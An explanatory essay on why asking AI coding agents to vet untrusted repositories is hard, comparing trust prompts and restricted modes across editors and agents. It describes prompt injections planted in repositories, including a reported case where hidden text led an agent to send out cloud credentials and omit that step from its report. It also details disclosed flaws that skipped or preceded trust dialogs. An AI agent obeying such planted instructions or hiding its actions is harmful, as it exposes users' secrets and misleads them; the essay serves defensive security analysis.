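# The Trust Bootstrapping Problem When AI Agents Help Evaluate Untrusted Material

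## Why asking an assistant whether something is safe already requires trust

The trust bootstrapping problem in computer security arises when a person asks an AI system to judge whether material is safe, such as a folder of code, a document, or an add-on for the system itself. Often the system will not start work until the person has declared the material trustworthy, which is what the person wanted to find out. If the system does start, it has to read what a possibly hostile author wrote, which gives the author a chance to influence the answer. The problem became practical when programmers began giving unfamiliar code to AI systems that can run programs as well as discuss them.

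Suppose a recruiter sends a job-seeking developer a link to a repository (a project folder on a code-sharing site such as GitHub) and asks them to fix something in it as a take-home test. Before opening it, the developer wants to ask an AI assistant whether it is safe. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign, Contagious Interview, in which attackers have posed as recruiters and sent out such repositories since at least December 2022. In recent cases, the victim opens the folder in the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which displays a prompt asking whether to trust the repository's author. If the victim agrees, the editor automatically runs a task file from the repository, which downloads a backdoor. The attackers then go after cloud credentials, signing keys, password stores and cryptocurrency wallets.

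Reading the code yourself doesn't reliably show whether it is safe. The developer enxtur (2025) read every file in a small interview project and saw nothing suspicious, but still felt the need to ask the AI assistant in the Cursor editor to check it for anything malicious. Elastic Security Labs found take-home projects with malicious payloads inside SVG image files, where a code reviewer has little reason to look.

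In *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer*, Imankulov (2026) recounts how a recruiter for a small crypto startup sent him a public repository and asked him to look at its "deprecated Node modules issue". He rented a throwaway server, copied the repository there, and started an AI assistant called Pi with only its tools for reading, listing and searching files. The assistant flagged a file of about 250 lines that was disguised as a test suite. The file assembled a web address from fragments and ran whatever the server at that address sent back. The project's startup file loaded the fake tests, and a script ran the startup file automatically after `npm install`, the ordinary command for installing a project's dependencies. Installing the dependencies, the first step in doing what the recruiter asked, would therefore have run the malicious code. Imankulov judged using the assistant more productive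 than reading the code unaided, because it flagged in seconds a backdoor disguised as a beginner's sloppy work.

So it is worth asking an assistant whether something is safe. But Imankulov was suspicious from the start, knew to use a machine with nothing on it, and could restrict the assistant to read-only tools with a single command. Most people who ask the same question have none of these advantages.

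### What an agent is made of

The assistants in these stories are agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them read files, run commands and call services. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) divides a coding agent into a model, a set of tools and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The model receives the conversation so far and proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model will see next, and the loop repeats. Because the model cannot access the disk on its own, any limits on what it can do are in the harness. Anthropic makes this point about its own coding agent, Claude Code, in which the software enforces permission rules while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

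A repository can contain project configuration, meaning files that change what an editor or agent runs, allows or is told, such as the task file in the fake interviews. It can also contain skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Its configuration can name MCP servers for the agent to start or connect to. These are programs or services that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, which Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

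The material can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction. Bouras and colleagues treat only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. They treat everything from the repository as untrusted, including its documentation, comments, skills and command output. The model receives all of this as text in one conversation, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts carry the user's authority.

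### The permission circle

In the permission circle, the agent will not run until the user trusts the folder, but the user wants the agent's help deciding whether to trust it. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* advises users to keep a project in restricted mode until they have reviewed it for malicious content, but restricted mode "disables agents in that workspace". This mode, the default for unfamiliar folders, also turns off code execution and much of the project configuration. Opening the folder in VS Code's separate window for agents does not help, because the two windows share one trust setting.

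This is deliberate. An agent in VS Code can change code, run terminal commands and make web requests, and any file in the folder may end up in the model's context. An agent working in a hostile folder is therefore close to the worst case restricted mode is meant to prevent. The design leaves the review to a person, who can still browse and edit the files. A separate VS Code guide lists what that person should check before granting trust: tasks, MCP server commands, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's session.

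The problem is circular only for people who can't review the material unaided, which may be nearly everyone. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) observes that an attacker needs only one hiding place, while a reviewer has to find them all. It adds that vendors usually advise opening only repositories one trusts, but that deciding which to trust can be impossible.

The circle is a product decision, though, and other products are designed differently. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a folder-trust feature that is off by default. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, when the feature is on, the program scans a new folder before asking for trust and lists its commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings. If the user declines, the agent still runs in a "safe mode", in which it ignores the project's own settings, connects to no MCP servers, and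 asks before using any tool. The developer with the take-home test could ask the agent about the folder's safety in this mode without first trusting the folder.

### The evidence circle

In the evidence circle, the agent can run, but the material it reads can influence its verdict on whether that material is safe, so the verdict may be unreliable.

Running the agent on a disposable machine, with no credentials to steal and nothing to damage, would remove the permission circle, but the repository's author would still have written most of what the model reads. The author could add a comment above odd-looking code saying that security scanners always misreport the file, or a line in the documentation telling the agent that a previous audit found the project clean. The model has to read this text to evaluate it, which gives an injection a chance to work. Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) documents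 an interview repository that contained no malware, only hidden instructions that led a developer's agent to collect cloud credentials, send them away and omit the step from its account. An attacker could steer a safety verdict through the same channel, and the agent would only have to give a wrong answer, though how often this succeeds is an empirical question.

Human reviewers can be deceived too, and the sloppy style of Imankulov's backdoor was presumably meant for them. But when a comment contains a request for reviewers to ignore a file, a person will usually look harder at that file, while a model may comply.

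The two circles need different remedies. A better sandbox protects the developer's machine but doesn't make the assistant's verdict more reliable. A model that no text could mislead would give reliable verdicts, but a developer still couldn't use it if their editor blocked it from starting.

### One click, two kinds of trust

Much of the confusion comes from the word "trust", which can mean a permission or a belief. In the first sense, a user who trusts material lets it load settings, run code or instruct the agent. The security paper *How to trust systems* uses the second sense, defining trust in a system as the belief that it will resist attacks from malicious agents, and adds that one should say what purpose the trust is for. A person can grant permission without holding the belief, as an analyst does when running a virus on a machine kept for that purpose. Security engineers mostly use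 the word in a sense closer to permission. They call a system trusted if its failure would break the security policy, whether or not it deserves that reliance.

In VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, trust "permits access or execution" but does not certify that results or actions are safe. The prompts are less clear. VS Code's button for refusing trust reads "No, I don't trust the authors", which is a statement about people. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* records that in May 2026 Claude Code asked whether the folder was "a project you created or one you trust", with "Yes, I trust this folder" preselected. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position was that accepting amounts to consent to the project's full configuration. Adversa AI replied that a reasonable user takes the question to be about the code inside. Anthropic is right about what the click does and Adversa AI is right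 about how the question reads, so the user grants a permission by answering a question about belief. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip it, and the folder question remains for the other permissions.

The developer with the take-home test doesn't know yet whether the folder is safe. VS Code won't run the agent until the developer trusts the folder, which gives them a practical reason to click yes anyway. Datadog Security Labs describes attackers who rely on this and need the victim only to trust the folder so that the agent can work normally. The editor then lists the folder as trusted, even though nobody has checked it.

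### The material, the harness and the verdict

The developer asks only about the folder, but is relying on the material in it, the agent's harness and the agent's verdict. Any one of these can fail even if the other two don't.

The harness has to enforce its stated restrictions, including waiting for the developer to say whether they trust a project. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* showed that Claude Code ran a routine Git command before asking that question, and that a setting planted in the project could make the command run an attacker's code. The attacker's code could therefore run before the developer had a chance to say no.

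An assistant's verdict that something is safe needs its own supporting evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an agent's report on its own finished work "is not an independent observation". In one case it describes, an agent's claim to be done matched its context (the text in front of the model) but not the repository. Likewise, in a safety review, "I found nothing malicious" may accurately summarize the files the agent read, even though the repository's payload sits in an image it never opened.

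A warning that points to a specific location also deserves much more weight than an all-clear from the same agent, even when the agent sounds equally sure of both. When Imankulov's agent reported a backdoor, it named a file, so anyone could look at the line. An all-clear gives no line to check, and it is the verdict a hostile author would try to produce.

### Beyond repositories

The same problem arises outside job interviews, and even without code. Datadog Security Labs showed that skills in a repository could run commands before the model had seen their text, although a skill may look like a page of instructions for the agent to assess. An MCP server is harder to review safely. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that the server's tool descriptions enter the model's context on connection, so an agent that must read them to judge the server has already been exposed to them.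 A scientific paper under review runs no code and needs no trust prompt, but a sentence buried in it can still tell the reviewer's agent what to conclude.

In all these cases, the question "Is this safe?" is too broad. It seems to call for one answer, so the prompts request a single grant of access, large enough for anything the user might later want to do. Narrower questions require much less access. An agent can investigate whether installing the take-home project would run hidden code by reading its files, without running anything, using the network or having access to passwords. To find out what the attacker's server would send back, the agent does have to run the code, but it can do so on a machine that holds nothing of value. It needs the developer's own files and accounts only to fix the bug as an employee might, and even then VS Code's guide advises limiting tools and credentials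 to the task.

The working idea is to grant only the access needed to answer the next question, then use the answer to decide whether to go further. Imankulov could have run the payload on the rented server to see the second stage, but chose not to, because the repository ran whatever a stranger's server sent it, and knowing that was enough to answer the question. This approach helps with the permission circle, since a folder can stay untrusted while an agent reads it. It helps much less with the evidence circle, because a hostile author can reach the model through what it reads.

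## What restricted modes switch off before trust is granted

A code editor can run a stranger's program even if its user only meant to look at some files. Writing for VS Code in July 2021, Chris Dias gave the example of a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes. When the developer makes a small edit, the editor loads the linter from the project's folder instead of the copy installed on the machine. If the project's author has tampered with that linter, the edit runs the author's code. Restricted modes exist to prevent this. Whether they also switch off the agent matters a great deal to the developer with the take-home test.

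### What VS Code does with an unfamiliar folder

When someone opens a folder, VS Code checks whether that folder or any folder above it is on a list of trusted folders. If not, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode and displays a banner with a link for granting trust. Restricted Mode turns off agents and disables or limits the terminal, tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions.

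VS Code won't open a terminal in an untrusted folder. The shell, the program that interprets the commands a user types, can also run code from the current folder by itself, for instance by loading a `.env` file that the project supplies. Users who have configured their shell not to do this can change a setting to get the terminal back.

Tasks are commands that a project defines for jobs such as building the program. They are stored in the project's `.vscode` folder, so everyone who clones the repository gets them, including the victims of the fake interviews. VS Code doesn't list or run tasks until the user trusts the folder. It also blocks debugging, which launches a separate debugger program and can start a task first. Some project settings tell the editor which program to run, and a hostile author could use them to point to malware. VS Code ignores those settings and applies the others.

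Extensions are harder to handle because thousands of outside developers write them and VS Code can't easily tell what each one does with a project's files. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, each extension's developer declares whether it works fully, partly or not at all in Restricted Mode. If the developer declares nothing, VS Code turns the extension off, unless it has no code of its own to start, as with themes. A developer who declares partial support can also list settings that an untrusted project must not control, and VS Code then gives the extension only the user's own values for them. The built-in PHP extension protects the setting for the path to the PHP program this way.

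All this depends on the extension's author being honest. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) found 542 extensions that declared full support, and pointed out that a malicious developer could make the same declaration to keep an extension running in Restricted Mode. Many of the 542 declarations are presumably correct, but Microsoft warns users that Workspace Trust can't stop a malicious extension from running code. Restricted Mode protects users from a malicious folder if their extensions are honest, but a malicious extension gives an attacker access to the editor whichever folder is open.

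VS Code skips Restricted Mode in some situations. A window with no folder open has full trust by default, although VS Code asks before opening a loose file from outside a trusted folder. VS Code also automatically trusts some remote workspaces, including GitHub Codespaces (development machines hosted by GitHub) and running Docker containers that the editor attaches to. Microsoft reasons that users should already trust these managed environments. As a result, the editor might automatically trust a take-home test that a cautious developer has put in a container. This could do a lot of harm if the container holds cloud credentials, but does little if it is otherwise empty.

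### Why the question is about authors

Before 2021, the VS Code team dealt with dangerous features one at a time. An extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, warned users about scripts embedded in them. The extension for ESLint, a popular linter, needed its own dialog because it ran as soon as a project loaded. Dias called this a losing battle. Users saw several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project, and the team had to add another whenever someone found a new vulnerability. Workspace Trust, which arrived in version 1.57, combined the prompts into one decision about whether to trust the folder.

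Dias explained that the team asked about the authors because the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, while the user often knows whether it came from their employer, a friend or a stranger. That's a reasonable division of labour for most of the folders a programmer opens. It doesn't help much with the take-home test, where the developer knows the code came from a recruiter they have never met. Dias's answer for code from a random person on the internet was "definitely not", but the developer has to run the code to do the test. Reading the files first isn't fully reliable either. Dias warned that attackers can use Unicode tricks, which exploit unusual text characters, to hide malicious code from a reader.

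The team's original design started every unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. In testing, people ignored the notification and didn't see the new security icons. Usage data showed that very few granted trust this way. In user studies, participants thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team switched to a large dialog that appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder. To make up for the interruption, they added an option to trust the parent folder and everything in it, so many users would rarely see the dialog again.

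Five years later, in version 1.126, released on June 24, 2026, Microsoft changed the default back to opening new folders restricted. According to the release notes, the dialog interrupted people before they could look at a folder's contents (Visual Studio Code, 2026). The new default for `security.workspace.trust.startupPrompt` is `never`, the value Dias was already using in 2021. Users who prefer the dialog can restore it by changing the setting to `once`.

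A victim of the fake interviews would now see a banner when they open the folder, and the editor would ask whether they trust the folder only if they click the banner or try to use a blocked feature. This should prevent some hasty clicks. But the release notes don't mention any new user tests, so it's unclear whether people now understand the restricted state or will again think the editor is broken. They may have had enough practice since 2021 to recognise the restricted state.

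The new default doesn't help someone who trusted a parent folder years ago and still clones everything into it. VS Code applies the parent's trust to every subfolder, so the take-home test would open with all features on. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another. Version 1.126 also removed a "Trust Parent" button from the trust settings, because users could easily mistake it for the "Trust" button beside it and trust more folders than they intended.

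### The document that asked to be trusted

Microsoft Office had a similar problem long before coding agents existed. Its Protected View opens documents from the internet read-only, with a button at the top to enable editing. Another button enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document. Attackers responded by putting fake official notices in their documents, instructing readers to click the buttons to view the file. They might claim that the file was encrypted or came from an older version of Office. This worked partly because the attacker had written everything the reader could see apart from the warning. In an editor's restricted mode, a hostile repository's README, the introductory file that most people read first, could similarly persuade users to grant trust.

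More alarming warnings were unlikely to help. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative said in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that "a user will click on any warning dialog, regardless how dire the message" to open a document. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) points out that Office already technically blocked macros by default, but users could enable them with a single click. On February 7, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove that option for files from the internet. The only button on the new warning led to an article about the risk. People who need the macros can still enable them in other ways, such as by designating the folder a Trusted Location.

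The best-known figure on the effect comes from the security company Proofpoint, which found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022 (Mello, 2022, *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action*). This is awkward as evidence for the block, because the whole measured decline came before the block reached the Current Channel. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, preview users began receiving the change on April 12, 2022, Current Channel users on July 27, and some enterprise users only in January 2023. Attackers may have begun to abandon macros once they knew the button was going, which would suggest that they had depended on it, but the figure doesn't show whether this or something else caused the decline. It also counts attachments sent, not computers infected, and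 attackers who gave up macros could switch to other methods.

VS Code's 2026 change is closer to Protected View than to the macro block, because it makes the restricted state the default but lets users leave it easily. Dias said trusting a folder from the banner takes "two quick clicks". Microsoft could remove the button from Office because most readers don't need to run a program inside a stranger's document. Removing it from a code editor would be much harder, since developers usually download a project to run it. An editor can instead give people fewer reasons to leave restricted mode early, for example by letting them use an agent there.

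### Switching the agent off, or only the project's configuration

Snowflake's *Security* describes a restricted mode similar to VS Code's in CoCo Desktop, the data company's editor with a built-in agent. In the editor view, the user can't use the agent's chat in an untrusted folder, and the project's hooks, MCP servers and skills stay off. The user can still edit files and open a terminal, so the shell risk that led VS Code to block the terminal remains. Adding a folder in CoCo Desktop's separate agent view requires trusting it, which also marks it as trusted in the editor view.

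Snowflake recommends a read-only Plan Mode for unfamiliar content, which seems to suit the developer with the take-home test. However, the developer can use it only after trusting the folder, because the agent's chat is unavailable until then. Snowflake also tells users to vet untrusted sources before letting the agent read them, but the developer wanted the agent to do that vetting.

Other products keep the agent running but ignore the project's configuration. Gemini CLI does this in its safe mode, and IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a very similar mode in Bob, IBM's coding agent. OpenAI's agent, Codex, skips an untrusted project's settings, hooks and rules, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. Depending on the user's setup, it may also start in a read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Mistral's agent, Vibe, keeps running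 without the project's configuration if the user declines to trust a folder, as described in Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. The code editor Zed restricts every new folder, but the restrictions don't cover its agent.

| Tool | Agent before trust | What the tool blocks or ignores | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Off | Terminal, tasks, debugging, some project settings, extensions without declared support | New folders open restricted |
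| CoCo Desktop (editor view) | Off | Project hooks, MCP servers, subagents, skills and prompt files | Restricted until trusted; the mode is in preview |
| Gemini CLI | On, with a prompt before every tool | Project settings, `.env` files, all MCP servers, all custom commands | Google's documentation conflicts |
| IBM Bob | On, with a prompt before every tool | Project settings, instructions, skills, subagents, custom modes and MCP servers | Asks when a folder first opens |
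| Codex | On, sometimes read-only | Project settings, hooks and rules | Read-only start depends on setup |
| Zed | Not among the listed restrictions | Project settings, tasks, debugging configurations, language servers, project MCP servers | New folders open restricted |
| Mistral Vibe | On, under its usual approval rules | Project settings, skills, agent files and instructions | Asks only if it finds such files |

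Turning the agent off avoids the evidence circle, because the agent gives no verdict for a hostile author to influence. But the permission circle remains, and the developer has to review the project without the agent's help. Keeping the agent on breaks the permission circle. IBM recommends starting in untrusted mode to understand an unfamiliar project before deciding whether to trust it.

The evidence circle remains, though, because ignoring a project's configuration doesn't necessarily keep its text away from the model. Many repositories contain a file called `AGENTS.md`, which holds instructions for coding agents. In safe mode, Bob's harness doesn't automatically load this file as guidance. But if the developer asks Bob to check the whole repository for anything malicious, Bob may well open `AGENTS.md` as one more file to inspect, and the model will then read the same instructions, which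 could still mislead it.

### What the agent can still do

The tools available to a model matter when it reads hostile text. In safe mode, Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers, including the user's own, and doesn't load custom commands, even the user's personal ones. Bob's documentation mentions only the MCP servers configured in the project. Codex still loads the user's own configuration, which can include MCP servers, and Zed starts the user's global servers as usual. A developer who has connected an agent to their email may therefore still have that connection available while the agent reads a stranger's repository. Even if the email server is trustworthy, text in the repository could lead the model to use it, with only the agent's ordinary approval prompts to prevent this.

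The products also differ in what they let an agent do without asking. If a user declines to trust a folder, Gemini CLI and Bob prompt before running each tool, even if the user normally approves tools automatically. Mistral doesn't list any such change for Vibe. Vibe's default mode approves file edits automatically and asks before most shell commands, so the agent could still edit files in an untrusted folder without asking. Mistral recommends a stricter mode, `ask`, for exploring an unfamiliar codebase, but the user has to select it.

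Codex recommends read-only access for a folder without version control, the record of changes that lets a developer undo mistakes. For a folder with version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there without asking, inside an operating-system sandbox with the network off by default. The distinction makes sense as protection against the agent's own mistakes, which are easier to reverse with a history of changes, but it's a poor guide to whether the author is honest. A repository cloned from GitHub has version control whoever wrote it, so Codex would recommend the wider access for the take-home test. The developer can avoid this by starting Codex with `--sandbox read-only`.

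### What a prompt covers, and who sees it

Vibe asks about trust only if it finds files that could configure or instruct an agent, such as an `AGENTS.md` file or a folder of skills. It lists these files but doesn't analyse them. Asking less often may make people take each prompt more seriously, but a backdoor disguised as a test file, like the one in Imankulov's repository, wouldn't trigger a prompt because it isn't agent configuration. If Vibe starts without asking, the user learns only that it found no project configuration to load.

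Gemini CLI goes a little further. Before the user grants trust, its trust dialog flags some dangerous settings, including ones that would approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. If the scan is an ordinary program matching known settings, as it appears to be, a persuasive comment can't suppress its warnings. However, the scan doesn't detect malicious code elsewhere in the project.

It's unclear how many Gemini CLI users see this dialog, because the documentation is inconsistent. The *Trusted Folders* page describes the feature as off until users enable it, while the settings reference lists it as on by default. Anyone relying on safe mode would need to check their own settings. If the feature is off by default, it mainly protects people who already know about the risk, because a developer who has never heard of a malicious task file is unlikely to look for it.

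Gemini CLI stopped serving individual, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, which directs those users to Google's Antigravity products. Antigravity's command-line agent asks for permission to trust the folder when it first starts, as Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows. The prompt alone doesn't establish whether a user who declines gets a limited agent, as in Gemini CLI, or no agent at all.

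Automated runs need separate handling because nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. With folder trust enabled, Gemini CLI stops with an error if an automated run starts in an untrusted folder, unless the operator has told it to trust the folder for that session. Vibe never prompts for trust in automated runs, but operators can pass a `--trust` flag to load the project's configuration. An operator who sets such a flag for every job trusts in advance every repository those jobs will open. In April 2026, Google changed how Gemini CLI handles trust in automated runs. The advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes the underlying problem as remote code execution through bypasses of workspace trust and of the list of allowed tools.

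## Code that runs before the trust prompt or on a single click

Restricted modes only protect the developer if the harness applies them in time. Before a harness can ask about trust, it has to find the project, read its own settings and check whether the user has already approved the folder. In several products, files from a stranger's repository could take effect during these steps, and some could stop the trust prompt from appearing. Even when the prompt appears in time, accepting it may permit much more than the user expects.

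### What happens when an agent starts

Products differ in the details, but a careful harness would go through roughly these steps in this order.

| Step | What the harness does | What a hostile author could use |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the project | Finds the project's top folder, often by running Git | Git settings inside the folder, which can name programs for Git to run |
| Read settings | Loads the user's and the organisation's settings | The project's settings file, if the harness already reads it here |
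| Decide whether the folder is trusted | Looks for the folder in a list of past approvals | Any file that changes which path the harness looks up, or whether it looks at all |
| Show the prompt | Asks the user, if there is one | Names that the author chose and the dialog displays |
| Load project configuration | Applies the project's settings, hooks and environment variables | All of these |
| Start tool servers | Launches the project's MCP servers | The command that launches each server |
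| Run start-up commands | Runs hooks and collects background information, for instance with Git | The hooks, and variables that determine which program runs |
| Accept the first user message | Passes the message to the model | Any text the model then reads |

Ordinary software does nearly all of this before the model receives any input, so even a model that could resist every prompt injection wouldn't prevent an attack during start-up. Approval prompts for shell commands wouldn't prevent one either, because they apply to commands the model proposes.

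According to Anthropic's settings documentation, a project's settings in Claude Code override the user's own. Only the organisation's managed settings and command-line options rank higher. This lets a team share one configuration, but if the harness reads the project's file before the trust decision, a stranger's preferences replace the user's.

### When the repository influences the trust decision

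Sonar researcher Yaniv Nizry logged which files Claude Code opened and which commands it ran before its trust dialog appeared. An attacker could exploit one of those commands, `git status`, which lists changed files and can run a helper program named in the project's local Git settings. The command had already caused the same problem in VS Code before version 1.63.1 and in JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1. An ordinary clone doesn't copy the sender's local Git settings, so the attacker would need to deliver the project some other way, such as in a zip archive.

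Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the dialog. Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands at that stage, which left many settings to try, and looked for one that would make a command run a program. The first few attempts failed. One relied on the separate program that Git can open for paging through long output, but Git opens it only in an interactive terminal, which Claude Code didn't provide. Then Nizry found a setting that makes Git verify the signatures on a project's recorded changes, and another that names the program for doing so.

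Nizry also found two ways to run code through Claude Code's own settings file, which an ordinary clone does include. One was a setting that names a script to supply an access key, and Claude Code ran that script at start-up. The other was a hook that could run before the user answered the dialog. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by December 16, 2025, with the last fixes in version 2.0.71.

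Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* covers an earlier flaw that let a project's code run if the user merely started Claude Code in the folder. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) According to Adversa AI, version 1.0.111 fixed it by making the project's MCP servers wait for the trust dialog. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* counts three reports, between mid-2025 and January 2026, of exploits that relied on code running before the user had consented to anything. Each fix delayed reading and running the project's configuration until the user had accepted the prompt. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like an incoming request from the internet.

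A later flaw let a repository suppress the trust dialog. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, Claude Code set its permission mode, which determines how much the agent may do without approval, before deciding whether to show the dialog. It read the mode from several settings files, including the repository's. If the repository's file selected the most permissive mode, `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code silently skipped the dialog the first time someone opened the project. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), a copy of the original advisory in a database of open-source flaws, lists a publication date of March 19 and a severity of 7.7 out of 10.

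Version 2.1.53 fixed the skipped dialog, but repositories could still turn on the permissive `bypassPermissions` setting. Anthropic's documentation says it took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257. Between those releases, at least in the version Adversa AI tested, a red warning with "No, exit" preselected appeared before the setting applied.

Claude Code could also check the wrong folder when deciding whether to trust a repository. Git lets several working copies, called worktrees, share one repository's data, and a small file in each worktree records where that data is. Claude Code used this file in that decision, presumably so that users wouldn't have to approve every worktree separately. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* explains that Claude Code didn't check the file's contents. An attacker could put the path of a folder the victim already trusted in this file, and Claude Code would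 skip the trust dialog and immediately run the attacker's hooks.

The attacker had to know or guess a trusted path. Such paths often include the user's account name, so the attack probably works better against a chosen victim than against many strangers. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) gives the flaw the same severity, 7.7. Anthropic introduced this flaw in the trust decision in version 2.1.63, soon after fixing the skipped dialog, and corrected it in version 2.1.84.

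OpenAI has had this problem as well as Anthropic. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex, CVE-2025-61260, that let a malicious repository change where Codex looked for its home configuration. Codex could then load the attacker's MCP servers from the project without asking for approval.

More than ten months after the fixes in version 2.0.71, Anthropic was still fixing the kind of ordering problem Sonar reported. According to Anthropic's change log for October 30, 2026, `/ultrareview`, a command inside Claude Code, now checks trust before running Git. The version of the command that runs outside the session already made this check.

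### When there is nobody to ask

Many software teams use continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically tests or reviews each proposed change. If the server runs an agent, the harness needs a default answer to the trust question.

Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder by default when it ran unattended, and loaded the project's configuration and environment variables. An outsider could propose a change containing malicious variables, and a server using Gemini CLI to review the change might run the outsider's code. OSV's copy of the advisory rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity. Google fixed it in versions 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, and in version 0.1.22 of the tool that runs Gemini CLI on GitHub's servers.

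The advisory covers a second fault, in `--yolo` mode, which approves tools automatically. The mode ignored detailed limits in the user's settings, so a rule meant to allow one harmless shell command allowed any command. Unlike the folder-trust fault, which didn't involve the model, this one would have required a prompt injection to exploit, because the model had to propose the command.

Operators now have to set a variable to grant trust. Google tells those who handle strangers' contributions to read its security guidance and harden the job before setting the variable. These operators still declare a stranger's folder trusted, but they now do so deliberately and have a reason to restrict the server first.

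Claude Code still loads a project's MCP servers without asking in unattended runs, in sessions that other programs start, and in most cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Adversa AI demonstrated the risk on its own test repository. Within seconds of the job starting, a server defined in the repository sent the machine's environment variables, including a fake secret planted for the test, to an outside address. On a real system, those variables might hold keys for publishing software. Operators can exclude the project's settings or limit the session to servers they name. Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code unattended on untrusted contributions at all.

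### What one click permits

The flaw that Adversa AI calls TrustFall takes effect after the user accepts the trust dialog. The attacker puts two small configuration files in a repository. One defines an MCP server, and the other contains a setting that approves it on the user's behalf. In Claude Code 2.1.129, the version tested, pressing Enter at the dialog started the server immediately.

The server ran as an ordinary program with all the user's permissions. It could read login keys and other projects on the machine, and keep a connection open to the attacker. The attacker could write the whole payload into the command that launched the server, so a reviewer looking for a suspicious script wouldn't find one. Claude Code then displayed its usual screen, with no sign that the server was running.

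Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's MCP file could run code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers disabled, or refuse. The newer dialog omitted the warning and the option to disable MCP servers. It said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", although an MCP server could access files outside the folder.

Adversa AI found that three other command-line agents also started a project's servers once the user accepted the folder prompt. All three preselected "yes". Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor's agent gave a general warning about MCP servers, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, like Claude Code, asked only about the folder.

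Anthropic's security team declined the report because it fell outside their threat model, the attacks the product is meant to stop. By Adversa AI's account, the team treats the dialog as the security boundary, so code breaches it only if it runs before the user accepts, as in the 2025 flaws. The team considers accepting to be consent to whatever the project's configuration runs afterwards. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't give informed consent when the dialog leaves out what they are consenting to.

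Adversa AI also pointed out that `bypassPermissions` had a red warning, while the setting for approving MCP servers had no warning of its own. `bypassPermissions` lets the model use its own tools without approval, whereas an MCP server can run any program without the model doing anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that extra protection on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other. This is a fair reply to the charge of a broken boundary, but it doesn't address the complaint about consent. If the user's agreement is what makes running the code acceptable, the user needs to know that code will run.

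A fuller dialog would help some people more than others. An attacker can name a server "linter", and the developer with the take-home test has no easy way to tell whether it is one. The option to trust the folder with MCP servers disabled would help more, because the developer could use the agent without judging the servers. Adding more prompts also has a drawback, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Those prompts were requests for individual actions, most of them presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often people accept malicious folders.

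Claude Code now asks users to approve MCP servers separately, which should help because a cloned repository can't approve its own servers in an untrusted folder. But according to Anthropic's description of the commands for listing servers, Claude Code ignores approvals committed to the repository only until the user trusts the workspace. If start-up follows the same rule, an attacker could commit an approval to the repository and bypass the server prompt once the user accepts the trust prompt. Organisations can prevent this with managed settings, which a repository can't override.

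### Other ways to run code after the click

Codex asks users to review a project's hooks separately, even after they have trusted the folder. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs found that a project-level MCP server could run code in Codex without a hook. The server started as soon as the trusted project opened, even if neither the user nor the model used it. Codex's review covered hooks but not this server, although both can run a program the project's author chooses.

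The Claude Code test didn't need a server either. A project's settings can change environment variables, including `PATH`, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. Datadog Security Labs put a folder from the repository at the front of the list and placed a program called `git` in it. After the user accepted the trust dialog, Claude Code tried to run Git to collect information about the project and ran the repository's program instead. That program recorded that it had run, then passed the request to the real Git, so the session continued normally.

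In both tests, code ran before the user's first message, without a response from the model or a request to approve a shell command. Blocking `PATH` alone wouldn't fix the underlying problem, because other variables affect how Python, Node.js or the shell starts, and any program can use a variable in a way that causes code to run. Datadog Security Labs concludes that a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete.

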